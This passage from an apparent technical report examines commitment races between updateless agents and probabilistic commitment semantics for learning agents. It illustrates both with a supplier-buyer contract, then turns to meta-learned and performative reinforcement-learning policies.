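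Soto agrees, and says that he was simplifying when he described updateless agents as scared of information. But the agent has to decide from its prior which facts its actions will depend on, and it may decide badly. In the game of Chicken, an updateless agent that believes 0.05 adopts a policy of always daring. It can then safely read its rival's source code, but if it finds that the rival has the same policy, it still dares, and they crash. The information neither harmed nor helped the agent. Yudkowsky's claim is true by the agent's own prior, but that doesn't protect an agent whose prior is wrong about its rival.

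DiGiovanni makes a similar point about two updateless agents. If each ignores what the other demands, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and they may not have the same prior. An open-minded agent could revise its commitment if it had overlooked something, such as another impartial way to divide the gains. But each agent in the example had considered that the other might be committed and given this too low a probability, so neither had overlooked anything.

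Yudkowsky also thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a commitment. Suppose one player demands a share of $10, and a second player either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the first player demands $6 and Yudkowsky, as the second, thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by demanding more, however early the demand comes.

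In Chicken, the equivalent policy is to dare against a committed rival slightly more than one time in twenty. This deters the rival from committing, because it would then expect to lose more than 0.5 and would do better to hold off and toss the coin. If the rival commits anyway, the agent loses about 1.45 on average, instead of the 1 it would lose by always yielding.

The deterrent works only if the rival chooses its policy in response to the agent's. DiGiovanni asks why the agent should expect this when it refuses to choose its own policy in response to the rival's. The rival may be following the same reasoning and ignoring the agent's policy.

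Agents can also disagree about what is fair. In the example with 100 to divide, the agent that favours Nash's solution would accept a demand for 67 slightly less than three times in four, so an honest disagreement would prevent about one deal in four. Yudkowsky's policy still does much better than a commitment to fight every time.

An agent could expect to avoid this harm if all capable agents reasoned about bargaining in the same way, but DiGiovanni doubts that they will. Even agents with the same decision theory may model a situation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts. The most effective way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and agents with different histories will have different expectations. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than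 unfair ones. Dai is less sure than Yudkowsky that the problem has a good solution even in theory. He thinks the answer may be that every agent tries to win the race as cleverly as it can.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

One of Soto's readers suggested, as a compromise, that an agent should update on what it computes but not on what it observes. Such an agent has no reason to stop thinking, so it wouldn't rush to commit before it had considered its rival. It would still pay Omega in a counterfactual mugging based on a physical coin.

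An agent that follows the compromise would not pay in a counterlogical mugging, where the result depends on a mathematical fact such as a distant digit of π. It works out the digit, finds that it has lost and refuses, so it forgoes the gain that a policy of paying offered in expectation before the digit was known. The reader was willing to give up these gains because such muggings seem rare and an agent that expected one could commit to paying in advance.

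Soto replied that bargaining often creates equivalent situations, because an agent can compute what its rival will do. If the agent updates on the result, it yields whenever it works out that the rival won't. In Chicken, yielding means it loses 1 instead of 10, but a rival that knows how it reasons can make it lose 1 every time. Binding itself beforehand doesn't solve this, because the agent would have to choose its commitment before thinking about the rival, which is what started the race to commit.

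Soto also questioned whether anyone can draw a sharp line between computations and observations, citing the philosopher Quine, who denied that there is a clear boundary between truths that depend on meaning and truths that depend on fact. The reader answered that an agent has a channel through which observations arrive, and that everything it calculates internally is computation. This distinction is precise enough to build into a machine, but it oddly implies that an agent that calculated the digit of π would refuse to pay, while one that read the same digit in a table would pay unless it then checked the digit itself. Another reader said instead that a mathematical question has only one possible answer, which unlimited computing power would reveal, whereas empirical evidence distinguishes between possible worlds. By that standard, the digit in the table should count as mathematics.

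*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a stronger reason not to regret the lost cases. In a counterlogical mugging, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if a digit of π had been different. But there are many ways to calculate that digit, and they are connected to the rest of mathematics, so Omega would have to change everything else to change the digit consistently. Omega could instead alter only the most obvious calculations, but then the result would depend on how the agent calculates the digit.

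Suppose the digit is the one for which Omega pays. Omega imagines the other digit and considers whether the agent would hand over its money. An agent that calculates the digit by a method Omega has failed to alter still gets the true digit in the imagined case. It sees that something is wrong and pays, knowing that this costs it nothing in reality. An agent whose method Omega has altered notices nothing and refuses. Omega rewards only the first agent, though both may behave identically in the real world. This violates the fairness condition that Demski and colleagues used in their proofs.

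The argument is less convincing for bargaining, because a rival needs only a rough idea of how the agent would respond to each demand and doesn't have to imagine a different mathematics.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* also suggests a more useful line than the one between computing and observing. An agent should update on everything that the predictor holds fixed when it considers what the agent would have done otherwise. Suppose a predictor takes 1 from the agent if a bit is 0, and pays 2 if the bit is 1 and the agent would have paid at 0. The agent can look at an earlier bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the later one three times in four. Without looking, a policy of paying is worth

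0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

If the earlier bit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. If it is 0, the policy is worth −0.25, so the agent should refuse. Looking at the bit raises the average to 0.625, provided that the predictor keeps the bit the same in its imagined case. The general result is proved in the same way as Good's theorem, with policies in place of acts. For the same reason, an agent should use practice tosses that Omega takes into account.

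In the race, the right choice under this rule depends on why the rival committed. If the rival ignored what the agent would do, the agent's policy could not have changed the commitment, and the agent should yield. If the rival committed because it foresaw that the agent would yield, a policy of daring would have deterred it. The agent may be unable to tell which case it faces.

### Facts that would decide between the sides

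Whether early commitments help or harm depends partly on how similar the agents' priors are. If an agent knows it is facing an exact copy with the same information, it knows the copy will commit if it does. Committing would then guarantee a loss of 10, so neither commits. Agents are most at risk when their priors are unrelated and each is confident that the other will yield. With the payoffs above, committing stops being worthwhile once more than one rival in nineteen would refuse to yield. A modest number of agents that refuse to yield would therefore remove the incentive to race to commit, as long as the others knew about them.

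The effect of committing early also depends on how well agents can inspect one another. If neither can see or predict the other's commitments, committing early doesn't influence the other, so they have no reason to race to commit first. If each can see the other's policy before its own becomes final, they can notice that their commitments would conflict. The danger of conflict is greatest in between, when each expects the other to detect its commitment but binds itself before checking what the other has done.

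Agents that can inspect each other well could also make conditional commitments. An agent might commit to daring unless its rival has made the same conditional commitment, in which case they toss a coin. It loses nothing against an uncommitted rival and 0.5 on average against a rival with the same commitment. Programs that can read each other's code can already do something similar in a prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni cites McAfee's example of a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

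Bargaining is harder, because a rival may not want to take part. Yudkowsky has proposed that agents with incompatible demands make a series of offers, each worse for the agent making it and slightly worse for the other side, until they reach one that both accept. This wastes a little value but avoids a fight, and neither agent gains by starting with a greedier demand. DiGiovanni objects that an agent confident that its rival will back down may refuse to join, fearing that the rival will demand more once a costly conflict is no longer possible. The rival could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the agent had refused, and this may be hard to verify.

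*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) claimed that an agent could resist a rival's influence just by committing before it simulated the rival. Within four days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the method might keep slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster. For example, the supplier and the buyer might still reach a deal if the supplier had committed to at least 105 and the buyer to at most 95. But splitting the difference would give each a reason to start with a more extreme price, so the fallback deal has to leave both somewhat worse off than compatible demands would have.

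## How to specify a commitment for an agent that will go on learning

A commitment never to accept less than 105, or always to dare, is dangerous partly because nothing the agent learns afterwards can affect what it does. Better terms can let the agent act on what it learns. Much depends on whether the commitment binds the agent to an outcome, an action or a policy.

### What a commitment can bind

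If the supplier promises an outcome, such as getting a part to the buyer's factory by 1 March, it doesn't fully control whether it keeps its word, because the carrier may lose the part. If it promises an action, such as making the part in its own workshop and posting it on 20 February, it can be surer of keeping its word, but it can't switch to a cheaper workshop it discovers in January. It can also promise to follow some policy that is likely enough to get the part there on time, without specifying the policy.

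Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, argue that a commitment should bind the agent's policy. An agent controls its actions but not their results, so in their view it keeps a commitment if it follows a policy that had at least the promised chance of success when the agent made the promise. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*, compare this to surgery. The patient relies on the surgeon to respond to whatever the operation reveals, within the standards of the profession. A surgeon who does so can keep the commitment even if the operation fails.

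They define a commitment by a set of acceptable states Φ, a deadline T and a probability p. The agent is in one of several possible environments and has a prior μ over them. It must follow a policy π for which

Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | π, μ) ≥ p,

where S_T is the state at the deadline.

Suppose carriers lose one part in twenty. A supplier that always ships can promise delivery with probability 0.95. It has kept this promise even if the carrier loses the part, but it has broken the promise if it leaves the part in its warehouse. In both cases the buyer sees only that the part didn't arrive, so it can't tell from one failure whether the supplier acted in good faith.

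A long record is more informative. A supplier that keeps its promise to deliver each part with probability 0.8 will deliver five or fewer parts out of ten only about 3% of the time. The buyer might also watch what the supplier does before the deadline. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) develops a way to detect from an agent's actions that it has stopped following a plan to do what it promised. Zhang and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind assumes a committed agent pursues nothing else. Under that assumption, a supplier with several orders to fill could look as if it had abandoned one of them.

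### Why a promise with a probability is not empty

The probability in a commitment can allow for the agent's own later choices as well as for bad luck. Durfee and Singh describe a robot that can open a gate for a person by going to a switch. There is an even chance that a crowd will make the trip much worse for the robot, which finds out on the way. If that happens, the robot loses about 5 by going to the switch and about 0.8 by going somewhere safe, while the open gate is worth 3 to the person. The robot can therefore promise to open the gate with probability one half and go to the switch only if the crowd hasn't made the trip worse. Similarly, a supplier that delivers only when its cost is 40 keeps a promise of a 0.8 probability of delivery.

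Unlike a forecast, a promise limits what the supplier may do later. If it promises an 80% chance of delivery, it may not adopt any policy that had a lower chance when it made the promise. If it only predicts an 80% chance, it can change its plans the next day and issue a new prediction.

Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts with promises in a simulated maze, where one agent can walk down a corridor and shut a door to stop a wind that holds another agent back. The first agent learns only after setting out whether it will benefit from the walk. When it acted in its own interest and only forecast its behaviour, it shut the door one time in three, and the agents' combined reward was 13.50. This rose to 15.51 when it always shut the door. When it promised to shut the door with probability 0.7, the combined reward was 16.41, because it could learn its own rewards and then skip some of the trips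 that would hurt it most.

This definition is weak because the promise holds only relative to the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose a supplier delivers only when its cost is 40, and the probability of the high cost is 0.6 rather than the 0.2 it believed. It then delivers four times in ten, although it promised eight. If the supplier honestly believed 0.2, it has broken no promise under this definition, and the buyer is worse off because of the supplier's bad prior. A dishonest supplier could also claim to believe 0.2 while expecting 0.6.

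### Changing plans without breaking the promise

An agent that learns will want to replan, but it can't require the original probability each time it replans. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent promises to reach state D by its second step with probability 0.8. Its first step takes it by chance to B or C, and from C no plan reaches D with that probability. The agent's original policy met the promise by always going from B to D, and did not depend on reaching D from C.

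They solve this by requiring any new plan to have at least as high a chance of success as the old plan had from the agent's present position. At B, the agent must still go to D. At C, the required chance of success is zero, so the agent can do whatever now looks best.

In *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty*, Zhang, Durfee and colleagues had proposed a more lenient method. It required only that the new plan, together with the agent's past actions, would have kept the promise if the agent had followed it from the start. Zhang and colleagues later found that a dishonest agent could sometimes exploit this.

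For example, suppose the supplier promises a part with probability one half and plans to send it if a coin lands heads. After the coin lands heads, the supplier switches to a policy of sending the part only after tails, which would also have given the buyer an even chance at the outset. The supplier can make the opposite switch after tails, so the buyer never gets the part. Under the corrected rule, the supplier must send the part after heads, because its old plan was certain to send it in that case.

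### Commitment Constrained Lookahead

An agent with no prior over its possible environments needs a different definition of commitment. In their 2017 paper on minimising regret, Zhang and colleagues require the agent to reach an acceptable state with probability at least p in every possible environment. Their algorithm, Commitment Constrained Lookahead, searches for the best policy that meets this requirement.

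The algorithm starts with a list of possible environments, which have the same states and actions but may differ in the outcomes and rewards of those actions. A knowledge state combines the agent's physical state with the set of environments that its observations haven't ruled out. Before the agent acts, the algorithm computes every knowledge state the agent could reach in its first L steps.

The number L is the update boundary. For the first L steps, the plan may prescribe different actions in different knowledge states. After that, the agent remembers the knowledge state it was in at step L but responds only to changes in its physical state. If L = 0, the agent ignores everything it learns about its environment. A larger L allows more learning but takes more computation.

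The algorithm describes a plan by how often the agent can expect to take each action in each situation. It imposes two main constraints: the agent must behave identically in environments it can't yet tell apart, and it must keep its promise in all of them. Among the plans that remain, the algorithm minimises

max over k of [U*(k) − U(π, k)],

where U(π, k) is what policy π earns in environment k, and U*(k) is the most that any promise-keeping policy could earn there. The requirement of identical behaviour makes this problem hard to solve, so in practice Zhang and colleagues use a version that rules out random choices. This can increase the regret somewhat.

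The paper proves two main results. First, if at least one plan with a given L keeps the promise, the unrestricted algorithm finds one with the smallest maximum regret among all such plans. Second, if the agent could keep its promise while ignoring what it learns, any positive L does at least as well as L = 0.

Their Twin-States example has two states, A and B. In each state, the agent can make a safe choice, make an uncertain choice or move to the other state for no reward. The safe choice pays 2 in A and 3 in B. The uncertain choice pays a fixed amount in each state, but the agent knows only that this amount is 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B. The agent starts in A and has promised to end in A. The table shows the largest regret for different numbers of steps.

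| Method | 3 steps | 7 steps | 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the plans that are each optimal in one environment | 3 | 13 | 31 |
| Minimise regret one step at a time | 5 | 9 | 21 |
| Lookahead, L = 0 | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| Lookahead, L = 1 or 2 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Lookahead, L = 3 or more | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The uncertain choices could yield as little as 1 in A and 0 in B. An agent that knew they did and had 13 steps would move to B, take the safe 3 eleven times and move back, for a total of 33. The learning agent gets 1 for testing the uncertain choice in A and nothing for moving to B and testing the one there. It then takes the safe 3 nine times and moves back, for a total of 28. Its regret is 5, and more steps don't increase it, because the agent tests each uncertain choice only once. Testing both takes three steps, so raising L above 3 doesn't help.

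A larger L can even increase regret when the environments differ in what actions lead to. In a maze with an unknown number of slippery cells, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest regret at moderate values of L. The algorithm couldn't otherwise randomise, so it helped that the agent's memory of where it had slipped acted somewhat like a coin toss. The agent lost this advantage when L was too large. If only the rewards differ, a larger L never increases the largest regret.

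The algorithm helps the agent learn how to keep its promise, but not whether keeping it is worthwhile. A supplier that had guaranteed delivery could use the algorithm to find the cheapest workshop, but it would still have to ship even if every workshop charged 150.

### What later work changed

The 2020 article by Zhang and colleagues adapts the algorithm to an agent that has a prior and maximises expected reward. It also develops replanning at regular intervals, which saves much computation. In one test, a simulated rover had to sample as many valuable rocks as it could and leave the map by a deadline. Planning once with L = 4 earned 0.9, and L = 5 ran out of memory. When the rover looked only two steps ahead but replanned as it went, it earned about 1.3, close to the best possible reward of about 1.5.

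Judging the promise by a prior also lets the agent fall short in some environments if it makes up for it in others. In another test, the agent had promised to reach an exit with probability one half, and three layouts of the maze were equally likely. It went to the exit in two of them, which satisfied the promise, and in the third it found food and stayed there. Under the 2017 definition, it would have had to reach the exit at least half the time in every layout.

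The supplier faces the same choice of definitions. If it promises to deliver with probability 0.8 under its prior, it can default whenever its cost is 150 and average 48. If the promise must hold at each cost separately, it must ship four times in five when its cost is 150, which reduces its average to 40. The stricter definition protects the buyer from a bad prior, but not from an environment that the supplier did not list.

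Zhang, Durfee and Singh later studied how to choose p in *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (2020). For any fixed deadline, raising p never benefits the agent making the promise and never harms the agent receiving it. The paper proves that each agent's value, plotted against p, forms straight segments that get steeper as p rises. The best p for the two agents together is therefore zero, the highest feasible value, or a point where the slope changes for the agent making the promise.

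The supply contract has such a point at p = 0.8. Up to that point, the supplier can deliver only when its cost is 40, and it averages 48. Beyond it, the supplier must sometimes deliver when its cost is 150, and its average falls to 48 − 50(p − 0.8). The buyer gains 20 from each delivery, or 20p on average. Their combined gain is 64 at p = 0.8 but only 58 at p = 1, because each high-cost delivery spends 150 on something worth 120.

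In Zhang and colleagues' method, the agent making the promise offers a short menu of commitments and reports how much it values each one. The other agent adds its own values and picks the commitment with the highest total. This works when the agents share an aim, but if the first agent were self-interested, it would have a reason to misstate its values.

In *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023) study the agent that relies on the promise. This agent knows how likely the promised state is at the deadline, but not what will happen before then. If the supplier promises to deliver a part by March, the buyer can limit its risk by assuming that nothing will arrive early. If the supplier instead promises to keep a spare part in stock until March, the stock could run out at any time before then. They prove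 that several natural assumptions about timing fail to limit the loss for this second kind of promise, and suggest adding more detail to the terms.

### An exit clause for the supplier

Lowering p from 1 to 0.8 increases the total gain by 6 but costs the buyer 4. An exit clause can repair this. Suppose the supplier may cancel for any reason if it pays the buyer 20, the surplus the buyer would have gained from delivery. The supplier then ships at 40 and cancels at 150, so the contract is worth

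0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 20 = 44.

| Terms | Supplier at 40 | Supplier at 150 | Supplier's average | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver in both cases | 60 | −50 | 38 | 20 |
| Deliver with probability 0.8 | 60 | 0 | 48 | 16 |
| Deliver or pay 20 | 60 | −20 | 44 | 20 |

The supplier's worst case improves from −50 to −20 and its average rises from 38 to 44. The buyer gains 20 whatever happens, so if it cares only about its surplus, it no longer has a reason to insist on delivery in both cases.

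The supplier should leave the money with a third party at the signing, as with the earlier bond of 60. A deposit of 20 makes it ship at any cost up to 120, which is what the part is worth to the buyer, so it cancels only when delivery would waste money. Under the export ban, it would lose 20 by cancelling instead of 300 by delivering.

The clause also removes most of the disagreement between the views on what a learning agent should do. A supplier that acts on its current beliefs will follow this policy because it prefers the policy's action at every cost. A resolute supplier has no promise that it must keep at a loss of 50. Both can cancel without first deciding whether their prior was mistaken.

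In an older proposal by Sandholm and Lesser, each commitment carries a penalty that the agent pays if it withdraws. Durfee and Singh object that the recipient can't know how likely the agent is to withdraw. This matters less if the penalty fully compensates the recipient, but it is a serious problem if the penalty is too low. For example, a buyer whose assembly line would stop without a part needs to know the chance of cancellation to decide whether to keep a spare. The supplier could state that probability as well as agreeing to a penalty.

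### Conditions, release and renegotiation

Other ways to let the supplier out give different people control and rely on different evidence.

| Way out | Who may use it | What the parties must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Exit clause | The supplier | Whether the buyer received the part or the fee |
| Condition | The supplier, once the condition holds | Whether the condition holds |
| Release | The buyer | The buyer's consent |
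| Renegotiation | Both together | Both parties' consent and the new terms |

The supplier doesn't have to give a reason for using an exit clause, so it can't abuse the clause by misreporting its beliefs. The buyer has more opportunity to cheat, because it can exaggerate its loss when they set the fee. If the fee is 50, cancelling costs the supplier 150, which is no better than shipping, so the clause has no benefit.

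A condition could release the supplier from its promise if the part costs more than 120. If the price were cut to 95 to compensate the buyer, the supplier would average 44 and the buyer 20, as under the exit clause, and the supplier would never lose money. But the buyer would have to trust the supplier's report of its costs. If the part cost 40 and another customer offered 130 for it, the supplier could claim that it had cost 150 and sell it to that customer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the recipient usually can't observe the conditions on which a commitment depends or predict how likely they are. A condition can also be so broad that it makes the promise worthless. Durfee and Singh give the example of an agent that commits to its part of a joint goal unless a better goal comes along.

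Conditions that depend on the agent's own beliefs are especially easy to abuse. Suppose the supplier may cancel whenever it thinks the high cost is more likely than not. If the market report warns of a high cost, a supplier that fully trusts the report puts the chance of that cost at 0.69, while one that half trusts it puts the chance at 0.37. The buyer can read the report but can't check how much the supplier trusts it, so a supplier that wants to cancel will claim to trust it fully.

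The buyer and supplier could let the supplier cancel after any warning, since both can verify that a warning occurred. But some warnings are false alarms. At the original price of 100, the supplier would average 42.2 and the buyer 14.8, for a total of 57, which is less than the 58 they would get with no condition. A condition that is easy to check can be worse than none if it is only loosely related to what matters.

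If only the buyer can release the supplier, the supplier can't excuse itself, whatever it says it has learned. At a cost of 150, a supplier bound by the bond of 60 would pay up to 50 for its release, and the buyer would accept anything above 20, so they have to bargain over the difference. The supplier may claim that the part will cost only 125, to seem willing to pay at most 25, and the buyer may exaggerate its need for the part. Under the export ban, the supplier would pay up to 60, the size of its bond. If it were bound to deliver at any cost, it would pay up to 300, and the buyer could take nearly all of that. An exit clause avoids this by fixing the price of release before either side can exploit the other.

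Renegotiation can also change the terms of a contract that both sides still want. If a storm closes the port and the buyer no longer needs the part until April, both may prefer a later deadline. Durfee and Singh leave renegotiation out of their account. If nothing binds the supplier, renegotiation creates a risk for the buyer. A supplier with a cost of 40 could claim to expect a cost of 110 and threaten to default unless the price rises to 115. A buyer with no other source might pay, since the part is still worth 120 to it. The threat fails if the contract has the exit clause, because the buyer gets its 20 even if the supplier cancels.

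Some commitments work only if the parties can't renegotiate. In Chicken, once the rival has dared, both players would prefer that Alice swerve. If they could then agree to cancel her commitment to dare, the commitment wouldn't deter the rival from daring.

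## What policies training produces

The agents so far start with a prior and work out a policy from it. Engineers usually build learning agents by running a neural network through many practice episodes, adjusting it after each batch to improve its score, and keeping the policy that results. The practice episodes supply the agent's prior, and the method of adjustment largely determines whether it keeps its commitments, without anyone writing down a prior or explicitly deciding whether the agent should ship at a cost of 150.

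### The training distribution as a prior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how a network can learn to learn. At the start of each episode, the trainer clears the network's memory and draws a task θ at random from a distribution P(θ). The network then acts or makes predictions for some number of steps without being able to see θ. After a batch of episodes, the trainer changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its average loss. Over many episodes, that average approaches

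Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) · ℓ(π; τ),

where τ is a sequence of events that the task may produce and ℓ(π; τ) is the loss from following policy π through it. This is an ex ante expected loss, with the training distribution as the prior. If training succeeds completely, the network ends up with the policy that was best at the outset.

That policy has to learn within an episode, because the history is the network's only clue to its task. If the job is to predict the next observation and the loss is logarithmic, the best possible prediction is

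Σ_θ P(θ | history) · P(next observation | θ, history),

which is what a Bayesian with the prior P(θ) would predict. The weights stay fixed after training and the updating happens in the memory. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, the best predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. It needs to remember only two counts, so heads-then-tails leaves it in the same state as tails-then-heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on episodes of ten tosses, and its memory states formed a strikingly similar pattern.

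A trainer could produce a supplier for the easygoing buyer by making it decide whether to ship after reading the market report but before learning its cost. If one in five simulated parts costs 150, the trained supplier ships unless the report contains a warning, and it averages 42.2, as before.

A poor training distribution acts as a poor prior, even when the agent updates correctly. If only one simulated part in fifty costs 150, a warning raises the chance of the high cost to just 0.16, so the trained supplier ships anyway and averages 38 in the real market. The same happens whenever fewer than about 12% of the simulated parts have the high cost.

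A trainer who isn't sure how often parts will be costly can vary the chance between episodes and include many parts in each one, so that the network learns to estimate the chance from what it has seen so far in the episode. An export ban that never occurs in training is harder to handle. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's response to inputs it has never met depends on how well it generalises. For agents that train on an imperfect simulator, they suggest encouraging caution by adjusting the distribution of tasks to the agent's performance, which could mean giving it more of the tasks it does badly on.

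The policy also depends on the training signal. Ortega and colleagues describe a network that learns by copying experts who know the task. It learns to take each action with the probability that an expert would take it, given what the network has observed, which is a form of Thompson sampling. After a warning, the cost is 40 with probability 0.31, so a supplier that had copied experts who knew the cost would ship after 31% of warnings, although shipping is then worth −16 on average. Overall it would earn about 39.8 per contract. In longer tasks, such an agent may switch from one expert's plan to another's at every step. One remedy is to let it update only after a longer stretch, such as a whole episode, so that it follows one plan until then.

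*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough that the ideal solution can be computed. Over 500 episodes of 20 steps, the ten networks trained on each task behaved almost identically to the ideal agent. A map from the networks' memory states to the ideal agent's reproduced the right outputs, but the reverse map sometimes failed, probably because the networks remembered irrelevant details such as the order of coin tosses.

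These results support the theory where training converges and the network can represent the ideal policy. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states the same two conditions for in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its input without changing its weights. Sequence length is another limit, since every model in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) got worse on sequences longer than those in its training. A supplier trained on ten-contract relationships might therefore handle the hundredth contract badly. Mikulik and colleagues' tasks also did not include anyone trying to predict the agent.

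### Learners that others can predict

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners whose environment responds to their policy as well as their actions. In their example, a self-driving car tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which day it is, so they treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving looks better. Once many such cars are on the road and always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of these cars. The cars' journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

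A value-based learner estimates the return from each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every try. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores others. Bell and colleagues prove that if its policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes is best given that the agent follows that policy.

If the policy converges, the environment's response to it converges too, and the learner's estimates approach the true value of each action under that policy. If the policy still used an action that was worse than another, the better action would eventually have the higher estimate and the learner would move away from the worse one. This proof requires that the learner almost always takes its highest-rated action in the limit, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Bell and colleagues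 show that the estimates of several standard algorithms become accurate in the limit if the algorithms keep exploring, use suitable learning rates and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds 5, and the closed box holds 10 with probability p, the agent's own chance of taking only that box. Taking only the closed box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5, so taking both earns 5 more at every value of p. But the policy as a whole averages 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to take only the closed box, which earns 10. The learner instead moves towards always taking both, the only ratifiable policy, and earns 5.

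This depends on the predictor knowing the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of its randomising. If the predictor foresees the actual choice, the closed box is full whenever the agent takes it alone, and an ordinary learner can discover that taking only that box pays more.

Some ratifiable policies are good. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based learners find the best policy, which is to play each move equally often. A learner that doesn't explore enough can settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable in the full sense. If it always takes one box, it may never learn that taking both would bring more reward. Poor exploration can therefore preserve a bad policy as easily as a good one.

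Some learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, while Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent earns 10 for avoiding Death, 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo and 0 for meeting Death in Damascus. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In at least 20,000 runs at each setting, learners that gradually randomised less reached this policy reliably if they reduced the randomness slowly enough. A learner that takes its top-rated action except for rare exploration can't converge on this policy, because it never chooses between the cities with those probabilities.

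Bell and colleagues also tested rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for winning and −10 for losing, against an opponent who plays each move with the agent's own probabilities. Always playing rock would draw every time and score 0. The only ratifiable policy is to mix the three moves equally, which averages −3. In the simulations, learners that mostly took the top-rated move kept switching moves, staying with each one for longer and longer. The researchers suspect, but have not proved, that such learners never converge in this game.

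### What the standard gradient leaves out

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods for later work. These methods change the policy's probabilities directly, in whatever direction seems to raise the return. The supply contract example shows how the standard version can go wrong. The calculation is original to this report.

Let the supplier always ship at a cost of 40, and let d be its chance of shipping at 150. The demanding buyer responds all or nothing, which would hide the effect of small changes, so suppose instead that the buyer signs with probability d. A signed contract is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 50d = 48 − 10d, and the average return is

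J(d) = d(48 − 10d) = 48d − 10d².

Its slope is 48 − 20d, which is positive for every d from 0 to 1. Full delivery is therefore best and earns the familiar 38. The slope has two parts:

48 − 20d = (48 − 10d) + (−10d).

The first part is the gain from getting more contracts, and the second is the cost of shipping more often at 150.

The standard estimator multiplies the return from each episode by the rate at which the logarithm of the probability of the agent's actions changes with d. That rate is 1/d when the supplier ships at 150. The supplier reaches this point with probability 0.2d, ships with probability d and earns −50, so the estimate averages

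0.2d × d × (−50) × (1/d) = −10d.

Refusing earns 0, so it adds nothing, and at a cost of 40 the supplier's behaviour doesn't depend on d. The estimator treats the buyer's chance of signing as a fixed property of the environment, which is correct in ordinary problems, so it omits the change in that chance.

| Chance of shipping at 150 | Average return | True slope | Standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
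| 1 | 38 | 28 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 21.5 | 38 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 46 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 |

Training therefore reduces d, even though each step lowers the average return. It slows as contracts become rare and stops at d = 0, where the true slope is steepest. A value-based learner has the same problem. Once the buyer has signed and the cost is 150, shipping earns −50 and refusing earns 0 under any policy, so no policy that ships at 150 is ratifiable there.

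Counterfactual mugging has the same structure. With the smaller sums, an agent that pays with probability p earns 45p on average, but the standard estimate of the slope in p is −5, because the reward arrives in episodes where the agent takes no action. Training with this estimate therefore teaches the agent to refuse, even though the training objective is ex ante and favours paying.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) gave a general framework for this kind of problem in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, and they show that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy under certain conditions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) defines a performatively optimal policy as one that does best when each policy is evaluated in the environment it would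 bring about. The supplier example shows how bad a stable policy can be. If the supplier starts by delivering in full, the buyer always signs. The best response, if the buyer kept signing, would be to default at 150, for an average of 48. But when the supplier adopts that policy, the buyer stops signing. Every policy then earns 0, so retraining cannot improve on the supplier's policy.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) weakens the conditions for reaching stability by letting the learner draw its policy at random from a mixture. The learner can then always reach local stability, however abruptly the environment responds. For a single policy, local stability means that the gradient shows no improvement when the environment is held fixed. Global stability, which rules out improvement by any other policy, may be impossible even with mixtures. Neither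 kind accounts for how the environment would respond to a different policy. For the supplier, the gap from stability is 10d² by either measure, so always defaulting counts as perfectly stable, while always delivering has a gap of 10.

### Recovering the missing term

A trainer can recover the missing term by comparing the total returns of whole policies. Suppose d is 0.5. The trainer tries 0.6, which averages 25.2, and 0.4, which averages 17.6. Dividing the difference of 7.6 by the change of 0.2 gives the correct slope of 38. This comparison is noisy because it uses only the totals. The trainer needs about 150 potential contracts under each policy even to show that 0.6 does better than 0.4 by two standard errors.

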